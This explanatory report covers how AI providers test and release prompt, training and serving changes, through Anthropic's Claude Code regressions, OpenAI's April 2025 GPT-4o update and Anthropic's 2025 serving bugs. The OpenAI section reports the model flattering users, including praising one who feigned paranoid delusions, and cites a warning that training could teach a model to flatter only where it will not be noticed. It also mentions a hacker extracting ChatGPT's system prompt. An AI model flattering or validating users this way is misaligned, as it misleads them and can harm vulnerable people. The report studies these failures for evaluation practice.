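Most of that effort goes into noise, since one set may simply contain harder tasks than the other. Running both versions on the same tasks removes this problem. A task that both solve, or both fail, says nothing about which is better, so only the tasks on which they disagree count. If d is the share of such tasks and δ is the difference in success rates, then

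n = [z₁√d + z₂√(d − δ²)]² / δ².

With disagreement on 10% of tasks,

n = [1.96 × √0.10 + 0.84 × √0.0991]² / 0.0009 ≈ 870.

Among those 870 tasks, the engineers would expect about 57 that only the old prompt solves and 30 that only the new one solves. The advantage shrinks when the two prompts disagree more often, as they also do when a model's results vary a lot between runs. If Anthropic meant a relative drop, from 70% to 67.9%, the test has to be about twice as large.

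| Drop to detect | Separate tasks, per version | Same tasks, 10% disagreement | Same tasks, 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 67% | 3,760 | 870 | 1,740 |
| 70% to 67.9% | 7,620 | 1,780 | 3,560 |

Smaller tests would usually miss a drop like this. If the old and new versions run the same 300 tasks and get different results on 10% of them, the chance of detecting a three-point drop is about 38%. Finding no regressions in such a test is weak evidence that a prompt is safe. Anthropic hasn't published the size of its evaluations, so outsiders can't tell whether the original set had too few tasks or the wrong kind.

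Research on coding agents has the same limit. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) varied how two agents received a project's instruction file and evaluated 288 runs on 17 real tasks. It found no measurable effect on whether the agents solved the tasks, but it could only rule out effects larger than about 10 to 15 points, so it would not have detected a drop the size of Anthropic's.

Running many evaluations also raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent evaluations and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Anthropic tested many lines and found the drop on one evaluation out of a broad set, so it may have been due to chance, though this is less likely because both models showed it. Anthropic was right to act anyway, because removing the sentence had little downside and keeping it could have harmed a lot of work.

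The 3% also concerns only one instruction that was live for four days, not Claude Code's overall decline that spring. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, told Forbes his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. His figure combines defects, security problems and completion rates, so it isn't comparable to the 3%.

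### How sensitive models are to wording

Researchers have found effects much larger than 3% from edits that don't change a prompt's meaning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which accuracy differed by up to 76 points between two formats of the same prompt. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt shifted accuracy by up to 30 points.

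These are worst cases, and some recent models are much steadier. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on a small NVIDIA model, tested several versions of each prompt that differed in wording, amount of detail, position of the problem and answer format. It ran each version eight times and measured how much the average scores varied between versions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the standard deviation was 0.42 for NVIDIA's model and 1.91 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

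With a standard deviation of 1.91, two harmless phrasings of the same prompt typically differ by nearly three points, so a three-point drop after an edit is weak evidence that the idea behind it was bad. With a standard deviation of 0.42, the same drop would be a clear warning. Engineers can check whether the idea or its wording is at fault by testing several phrasings of the same instruction. If "be brief", "avoid long explanations" and a strict word limit all lower the score, brevity is the problem. If only the word limit does, rewording the instruction may be enough.

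Small changes to a prompt affect even the largest models. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered test questions without changing their meaning, which lowered average performance by up to about 21%. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by roughly 2%. These figures are only a rough guide to the effect of a system prompt edit, because *Brittlebench* changed the questions, while an operator edits the standing instructions above them.

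Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to an operator's in *Agent Skill Evolution*. They collected the first and last versions of 2,608 "Skills", files that tell a coding agent how a project works, and studied revisions that added or removed a rule they could check automatically. They tested these revisions on 21 models in single answers and on four complete agents. A revision added 18–19% to the input of a single answer, but had no detectable effect on the cost of an agent's whole session. Real agents load the body of a Skill only when they decide they need it, so a test that always includes the text in the model's input can give misleading results about an edit.

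### Was the motive speed or cost?

Many users didn't believe that Anthropic had made these changes to reduce delays. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company wanted to spend as little as possible on idle sessions and that latency was "a convenient excuse". Nolan reported widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it. Anthropic acknowledged to her that growing demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reported that Anthropic's API had recently been available 98.95% of the time, against an industry standard of 99.99%.

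In its reply, Anthropic said the problems "had specific technical causes that we documented in full in our postmortem". It also says it never intentionally degrades its models.

But Anthropic says all three changes were partly meant to save tokens. Medium effort helped users stay within their limits, deleting old reasoning meant that resuming a session used fewer tokens, and the length limit was a response to a model that produced more output. In a Hacker News reply to the user 6keZbCECT2uB, Cherny wrote that idle sessions had "led to outsized token costs for users". Under a fixed-price subscription, saving users' tokens also reduces the computing Anthropic has to do. Nobody outside the company can separate its interest in helping users from its interest in saving computation, and the two don't need to conflict.

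The reasoning bug doesn't fit the cost theory well, because it caused extra computation. The lower effort default fits better, because Anthropic knew it reduced quality somewhat and kept it for a month despite complaints. But Anthropic had announced that change in the product, so keeping it doesn't show an intention to deceive. Anthropic's early response to complaints did more damage to its credibility. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to answer the magazine's specific questions on the record. Nine days later, Anthropic confirmed that much of what users had noticed was real. By then, one user had published an audit of thousands of her own sessions.

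### Anthropic's new controls

Anthropic had already promised more sensitive evaluations after a series of faults in 2025. In April 2026 it made more specific commitments:

- It will run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue the line-by-line ablations.
- Engineers get new tools for reviewing prompt changes, and guidance to send an instruction meant for one model only to that model.
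- Any change that could trade off against intelligence gets a soak period, a broader set of evaluations and a gradual rollout.
- More employees will use the exact public build of Claude Code, instead of the version on which Anthropic tests new features.

The per-model evaluations would probably have kept the length limit from being released, if they include the evaluation that revealed the drop. A gradual rollout could have shown how users felt about medium effort while most of them still had high effort.

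The reasoning bug is the hardest of the three to prevent this way. Anthropic regarded the change as an efficiency improvement, so engineers might not have recognized that it could affect intelligence. Using the public build would have avoided interference from the internal server experiment, but the display change hid the bug in public builds too. A gradual rollout would have helped only if someone had compared resumed sessions separately. Anthropic's promise to give its automated code reviewer access to more repositories may help more here.

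Three months later, the team described its practice in an interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). A code owner must now approve every edit to the system prompt, and each model has its own version of the prompt. When Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that an edit made the product better, Cat Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence." She said the team starts with evaluations of whether Claude fixes bugs and passes tests. It is adding others for habits that annoy people, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue, but these don't yet cover everything.

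### Cutting a prompt by 80%

By then Anthropic had made a much larger edit than the one that failed in April, removing 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models and keeping the full text for older ones. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the team, said in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* that these models "want a smaller system prompt" and that examples tend to constrain them. He told Willison that strict prohibitions are also a problem because they can contradict what a user asks for later. The April word limit was one such rule. Shihipar said the cut took "a bunch of evals", but Anthropic has not published the results.

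OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.6. Willison quotes its finding that, in a sample of internal coding evaluations, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66%.

Shihipar's remarks led the hosting company Upsun to try the same on its own code-review agent. Upsun reports in *Prompts are the new legacy code* that it removed about 80% of the prompt and all four sub-agents, which handled parts of the work for the main agent. Its before-and-after tests on Claude Opus 5 showed no change in quality, while the cost per review fell by more than half and reviews finished about 25% faster. Upsun sells this product, so it has an interest in reporting good results. It also removed the prompt text and the sub-agents together, so the savings can't be credited to the shorter prompt alone. A test that restored only the sub-agents would have shown how much each change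 contributed.

### Quality complaints at OpenAI

Similar investigations of OpenAI's Codex show that the cause is often something other than a prompt. In October 2025, Codex lead Sottiaux, nicknamed Tibo, reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) that his team had found no single large fault behind complaints of declining quality. The team blamed a combination of smaller issues and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction, which shortens long histories.

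In May 2026, Sottiaux acknowledged two bugs that had degraded GPT-5.5 in Codex for 48 hours, according to Editor J's blog post *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*. In September, his team confirmed and fixed several defects affecting GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, after working with some of the users who had complained, the Chinese news site Sina (2026) reported. Anthropic had also relied on users' help in April, and it thanked those who sent feedback from inside Claude Code or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce.

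## Deciding to launch when tests and expert judgment disagree: ChatGPT in April 2025

Anthropic released its word limit and its history cleanup in 2026 because its tests had shown no problems. OpenAI had faced a harder decision a year earlier, when an update to ChatGPT did well on its measurements but some of its expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update and withdrew it within days because the model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with almost anything they said.

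The update was a newly trained version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Some people at first blamed the system prompt, partly because Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote on X that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In its full account, published on 2 May, OpenAI traced the fault to training. But the company did make three configuration changes that week: it moved ChatGPT's traffic to the new model, hurriedly edited the prompt, and moved the traffic back.

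### What each part of the review found

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small training changes separately and then combine them into a single candidate. In April they produced many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI eventually released the candidate known internally as HH.

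OpenAI describes four kinds of checks before a launch:

- **Offline evaluations** measure mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. For this update they generally looked good.
- **Spot checks**, which staff call "vibe checks", are long conversations between the model and experienced employees. Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its changed tone and style.
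- **Safety evaluations** could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, which it used more to track progress than to stop a release.
- **A small A/B test** compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Users liked the new model, and four employees told the Times that they were also more likely to return to it daily.

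None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included an instruction to avoid it, and company researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch review did not yet include this research. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so such a test was feasible.

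The two accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. The newspaper reports that the model was too eager to validate users and that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", so it may not have counted those discussions as a finding about HH. If the employees' account is right, the people who approved the launch could have learned exactly what was wrong.

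OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision is easier to understand if managers had heard only that the model felt slightly off, since a company can't cancel every update whose tone somebody dislikes. But before deciding, they could have turned that vague objection into a small evaluation in a day or two by asking each uneasy tester for ten prompts that produced a bad answer, running those prompts on the old and new models, and having other people compare the results.

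### How approval became part of the training

In the last phase of training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and reward signals score each one. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the finished model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including fresher data and work on memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

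A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that

total reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × approval score,

where w is the weight on users' approval. Someone asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer gets a main score of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.5, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. With w at 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With w at 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. If two changes each add 0.2 to the weight, either one can pass a test alone, but the two together train the model to flatter.

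The A/B test was also less independent than it looked, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to judge it. Training had already pushed the model towards a good result on the test.

### Why approval ratings could not reveal the fault

An A/B test can detect a fault only if the fault makes some measured number worse. Let s be the share of answers that are sycophantic, a the approval rate for ordinary answers and b the approval rate for sycophantic ones. Then

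overall approval = a + s × (b − a).

If users prefer sycophantic answers, b is larger than a, and every increase in sycophancy raises the score. Suppose that users approve of 70% of ordinary answers and 90% of sycophantic ones, and that an update raises the sycophantic share from 10% to 30%. Overall approval rises from 72% to 76%. With 10,000 ratings for each version, the margin of error on that four-point gain is about 1.2 points. With a million for each, it is about 0.1 points, so a larger test would only make the operator more confident in the wrong decision.

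A second metric solves this if it measures the fault directly and can stop the launch regardless of approval. In this example, graders read 200 random answers from each version and mark the sycophantic ones.

| Metric (invented numbers) | Old version | New version | Rule set before the test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up share of rated answers | 72% | 76% | Must not fall | Pass |
| Sycophantic share of graded answers | 10% | 30% | Stop if it clearly rises by more than 5 points | Stop |

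Even with so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 12 to 28 points, well above the limit. The operator has to set the limit before the test, or someone can argue afterwards that a popular model deserves an exception.

### Experiments on how users rate sycophancy

The example assumes that people prefer sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that system-level instructions had made either sycophantic or not. People who got the sycophantic version rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They were also more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise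 or otherwise repair the relationship.

This comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of sycophancy. The researchers told the other version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the ratings may partly show that people dislike being scolded.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by including a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, and they tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 participants, users of the sycophantic chatbot reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against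 5.70 on a seven-point scale). An A/B test that lasts a few days and records only what people do in the app would detect the preference but not the lower satisfaction.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ratings from a live product. It studied conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. In data from users who had left feedback, these conversations had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. But the researchers didn't assign people to conversations at random, so people who readily defer to a chatbot may simply be more generous raters.

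But people don't always reward more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made choices in tasks such as investing, forecasting and sharing money. A chatbot instructed to be extra sycophantic got lower ratings for usefulness and enjoyment than the ordinary version, which was already measurably sycophantic. The economists suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. For tasks like these, an approval test might have caught a sudden increase in sycophancy.

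Approval can also stay flat while a model becomes much less accurate. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini several system prompts. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the model finished with the right one 59.6% of the time without a special prompt, but only 8.7% of the time under the most sycophantic prompt. Yet the 200 people who discussed policy questions with the model gave the unprompted and most sycophantic versions similar ratings for respect, trust and satisfaction. The version told to put accuracy first got 81.9% right under pressure, but scored lower than the other two on respect and satisfaction. The accuracy figures come from a benchmark, not from the conversations people rated, so participants did not knowingly choose wrong answers. But an operator who looked only at the ratings would have had no reason to stop the most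 sycophantic prompt, and would have rejected the most accurate one.

These studies make OpenAI's favourable A/B result unsurprising, but they don't explain why so many users complained once the update was public. Average ratings may have hidden a minority who strongly disliked the new personality. Users who enjoyed a compliment the first time may also have tired of it after seeing screenshots of the same compliment throughout their feeds.

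People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than the others by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large difference. They may not notice it unprompted. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other model. An operator that wants user ratings to reveal sycophancy has to ask about it, for instance whether the answer agreed too easily, because users may give a thumbs-up to an answer that is useful or one that is flattering.

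### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. That left little time to monitor the update before the rollout was complete, and OpenAI does not describe any checks between stages. Chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users soon posted examples of the flattery. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". VentureBeat (2025) described another case in which ChatGPT called a user's joke product genius and suggested investing $30,000. More worryingly, it praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions.

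OpenAI spent the weekend watching usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt as a temporary repair, and on Monday it began a rollback, which it carried out over 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. When the rollback began, the flattering model had been live for everyone for about three days, in a product with 500 million weekly users.

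The rollback returned users to a version that still had the problem. OpenAI restored GG, the late-March update, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was one of the "last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### The prompts that outsiders recovered

OpenAI did not publish either version of the system prompt. The hacker Pliny the Liberator got ChatGPT to reveal its instructions before and after the change, and Willison posted a comparison. The earlier instructions were to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new ones were to "engage warmly yet honestly with the user" and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

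An extracted prompt is weak evidence by itself, as are Grok's replies about its own instructions, but the wording here is well supported. OpenAI confirmed that it had edited the prompt that Sunday. According to an update to Willison's post, it also said that the "vibe" phrase did not cause the fault, which it would be unlikely to say about a phrase that wasn't in the prompt. The timing is less certain. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) dates Pliny's second prompt to after the rollback, but OpenAI made the edit before the rollback began.

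The comparison is much weaker as evidence of what caused the flattery. Other observers reported that the "vibe" line had been in the prompt for much longer, whereas users were complaining about a change that had arrived that week. Separating the causes would require running both the old and new models with both the old and new prompts, which only OpenAI could do.

The existence of a repair prompt also does not show how well it worked. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in an online question session that system prompts were too blunt a tool to control something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully, according to VentureBeat. The GPT-5 system card says that prompts have a more limited effect than further training. Both statements come from OpenAI, which has reason to defend its decision to retrain. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that the effect can still be large, since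 a prompt alone raised their model's accuracy under pressure by more than 20 points, but they tested a different model.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did next

In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let more users test models before release and offer several default personalities. Three days later it added more specific commitments:

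- It would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block it, even when the A/B test looked good and the only evidence against it was qualitative.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would give spot checks more weight in the final decision.
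- In some cases, it would run an "alpha" phase before launch, in which interested users could opt in and give direct feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

By August 2025, OpenAI had acted on its promise to measure sycophancy. The GPT-5 system card reports an offline score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The April test lacked this kind of second metric.

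The sycophancy results come without a threshold for stopping the launch, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI treated the metric as a blocking test or only as a measurement. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the evaluation relied on a similar grader, it had the same weakness as April's thumbs data. Goldman reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned in May that training against sycophancy might instead teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

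Soon after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI also announced a subtle update that made the model warmer, because users had found it too formal. The company said people would notice touches such as "Good question". The notice, quoted by a user in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* on OpenAI's forum, said internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy" but gave no figures or known limitations. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that OpenAI had not explained how praising users' questions differs from sycophancy. The forum user was preparing to release a product built on GPT-5 and couldn't tell whether the change would also reach the API.

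OpenAI published much more evidence for a later update, but only after launch, too late for outsiders to use it in judging whether the model was ready. On 3 October 2025, the company deployed a new default model meant to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), dated 27 October, reported that the work had reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%. It also compared the new model with the August version, including on new evaluation sets for mental health and emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

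OpenAI also kept its promise to offer a choice of personalities, and by November users could select styles such as "candid" or "friendly". The promised alpha phase could have helped in April, because the people who complained most loudly on X are the sort who might volunteer. But it would have to collect written comments, because relying on thumbs-up ratings would repeat the mistake made in the A/B test. OpenAI promised an alpha phase only for some launches, so a launch without one does not break the commitment.

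The promise to let qualitative doubts block a launch is the hardest for outsiders to check, and it conflicts with commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily return visits were one of the measures on which HH had beaten the other candidates in April.

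## Releasing routing and serving changes in stages: Anthropic's bugs of August and September 2025

OpenAI's testers tried the new model before the April launch, and some of them noticed something wrong with it. A change to an operator's router or server code leaves the model itself the same, so fewer people think to check its answers. In August and September 2025, three faults of this kind degraded some of Claude's responses. Anthropic's usual checks, including a canary stage, had not stopped any of them.

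### How a canary for model serving works

Suppose an operator runs one model snapshot on 200 identical servers and wants to install faster code for choosing tokens. It puts the new code on four servers, the canary, and uses four others, still running the old code, as the control. The model, prompt and sampling settings are the same on all eight, so if the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the new code is the likely cause. Engineers compare errors, delays and answer quality. As with a prompt edit, they widen the rollout in stages only while the canary does as well as the control.

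The canary and control groups need to run on the same kind of chip because, as Google warns, a difference between them can come from the machines as well as from the change. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, so it would need a separate comparison for each kind that a change affects.

Programs can help judge answers. *RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that runs about 100 models at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group. After a new version passes its tests, it receives a limited share of live traffic, and engineers compare its errors, delays, resource use and "output abnormalities" with those of the current version. Optional monitors look for repeated token patterns and looping tool calls, which can occur even in requests that complete successfully. If something gets worse, the rollout pauses. Alibaba needs live traffic for these checks because some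 of its bugs appear only under sustained load, on mixed hardware or across many servers.

Engineers can't simply check that the canary gives the same answers as the control. Computers round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order, so a model's answers can change with the chip or with the other requests a server is processing. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, measured this at Amazon on about 25,000 test questions. When they ran the same small Llama model twice in exactly the same way, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. On an older chip, 2.7% switched. The model did not get worse overall in either case.

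As with a change of prompt, the test of a serving change is whether it makes more answers worse than better. When the researchers stored some of the model's intermediate results in a less precise format, 9% of the answers changed. About 1,240 went from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right, a net loss of 0.8 percentage points that chance is very unlikely to explain. Another low-precision version changed almost as many answers but lost no accuracy. In one large benchmark, the answers to nearly half the questions never changed across ten slightly randomised runs. An operator that tests many serving changes can leave those questions out and save almost half the computation.

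*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends adding a stage called shadow traffic before the canary. The operator copies live requests to the new version and records its answers, but users see only the old version's answers. This tests the new code with real prompt lengths and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). Google cautions that if the two versions share a cache, the copied requests can distort measurements of speed.

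A canary that runs only overnight could miss a fault that depends on load. According to Google, performance faults typically appear only under heavy load. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that requests to hosted open models were lowest at about 6–8 AM and highest at about 3–4 PM.

### Short requests on long-context servers

In summer 2025 Anthropic was preparing a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a one-million-token context window and had configured a separate pool of servers for it. On 5 August a bug began sending some shorter requests to that pool, where they got worse answers. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests.

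On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context pool. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, 20 times the original share. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

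Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds were much less exposed. The misrouted share of requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September, and it had reached every platform by 18 September.

Anthropic has not explained why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests. Kellogg, in *Anthropic full postmortem*, guessed that those servers ran a model with different training. If so, the router was switching some users to another model without notice. But different settings on the same model could also have lowered quality, and Anthropic says only that the servers were "configured for" the longer window.

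The load-balancing change shows a limit of testing each change alone. It may have worked as designed and still caused harm, because it increased the traffic affected by an older fault. An engineer who checked only whether the servers now shared the load evenly would have approved it.

### Stray Thai and Chinese characters

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the servers that run Claude on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

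Anthropic seems to have fixed the Opus models before it understood the fault. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quotes an early status notice in which the company reported 56.5 hours of lower quality on Opus 4.1, blamed "a rollout of our inference stack" and said it had rolled this back for that model. The times match those of the stray characters. If this was the same fault, it affected Sonnet 4 users for another five days, until Anthropic identified the misconfiguration and reversed it on 2 September. After an emergency rollback on one model, an operator should check the other models that received the same change.

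A simple program that counts answers with unexpected characters could have caught this bug in a canary. Suppose that one in 100,000 answers to English prompts normally contains unexpected Thai or Chinese characters, and that the bug raises this to one in 2,000. Among 20,000 answers from the canary, the program would find about ten, when it would normally find none. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

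### How approximate top-k dropped the likeliest token

The third bug was also in the code that chooses tokens on TPUs. This code finds the most probable tokens, an operation called top-k, and then draws one of them at random. Anthropic splits each model across tens of chips or more, so the probabilities are on different chips and an exact search takes longer. Anthropic therefore used an approximate search, which is faster and should make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter.

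The approximate search had a hidden fault, which reached users after a series of sensible steps:

1. In December 2024, engineers discovered that Claude on TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable token. The engineers added a workaround for this case.
2. They later traced the problem to rounding. Claude computes probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers to save time. The steps then disagreed about which token was the most probable.
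3. In late August 2025, they deployed new token-selection code that fixed the rounding. They believed they had solved the underlying problem, so they removed the workaround.
4. Without the workaround, the approximate search sometimes returned completely wrong results and left out the most probable token. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The workaround had been hiding the fault for eight months.

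Rounding can remove the most probable token. In a simplified example, that token has a probability of 0.5012, which the 16-bit format rounds to 0.5. One step takes the unrounded 0.5012 as the highest value. The next step keeps only tokens whose rounded probability reaches 0.5012, so it drops this one.

Losing the top token can ruin an answer. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" the model gives "Paris" a probability of 97%, "Lyon" 1%, and various other words the remaining 2%. Without "Paris", the other probabilities are scaled up to total 100%, and "Lyon" has a one in three chance of being chosen.

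The postmortem dates this deployment to 25 August in its short description of the bug and to 26 August in its technical explanation. The later date is more likely, because the timeline lists deployments on both days and Anthropic's status notices, in *Model output quality* (2025), also have what appears to be this bug starting on 26 August. Either way, Anthropic made two changes to how its TPU servers generate tokens within about a day, which made it harder to tell which change had caused any bad output.

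The bug was also hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations ran before or after the search and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code for that model on 4 September. It rolled back the code for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that matched the bug. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back that model's code too as a precaution.

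InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that the programmer Mike Hearn, writing on the forum Hacker News, criticised "the apparent absence of unit tests", which are small automatic checks of single functions. He had noticed that Anthropic's published test for the compiler problem only printed its results and that the company's remedies relied on more evaluations. His criticism has merit, because a program could compare the approximate search with an exact one on thousands of random inputs without running a language model. But the test would have to run on TPUs, because the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, and it would have to cover the right batch sizes. Even then, a test of the search in isolation might miss the fault, which depended on the surrounding operations.

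Anthropic eventually switched to an exact search. During the investigation, its engineers had found that exact search no longer slowed the servers as much as it once had, and the company accepted a small loss of efficiency.

### How a 30-point drop becomes a quarter of a point

Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose that Sonnet 4 normally passes 90% of some set of tasks and that misrouted requests pass only 60%. If m is the misrouted share of traffic, the overall pass rate is

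(1 − m) × 90% + m × 60% = 90% − m × 30 points.

When the fault affects 0.8% of traffic, the overall rate falls by 0.24 points, to 89.76%, and when it affects 16%, the rate falls by 4.8 points, to 85.2%. The last column below shows roughly how many separate requests an operator would have to score before and after the fault to detect the drop, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

| Requests in the comparison | Pass rate with the fault (invented) | Drop from 90% | Requests to score in each group |
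|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% misrouted | 89.76% | 0.24 points | 248,000 |
| All traffic, 16% misrouted | 85.2% | 4.8 points | 740 |
| Misrouted requests only | 60% | 30 points | 30 |

An evaluation of 300 tasks would have been almost useless in early August, because only two or three of the tasks would have reached the wrong servers, and the model would still have passed most of those. An evaluation that sent its tasks straight to a correctly configured server would have found nothing even on 31 August, because it would have bypassed the router.

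To get from the first row to the last, the operator has to record each request's length and which pool answered it. The pool's average score isn't enough, because the long-context servers were also handling the long requests they were meant for. With both facts logged, the operator might not need to score any answers. The number of short requests on long-context servers should have been close to zero, so an alarm on that number could have gone off on 5 August.

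### Sticky routing and contradictory complaints

Because Anthropic's routing is sticky, a user who reached the wrong server once was likely to stay on it, so the fault hurt some users much more than others.

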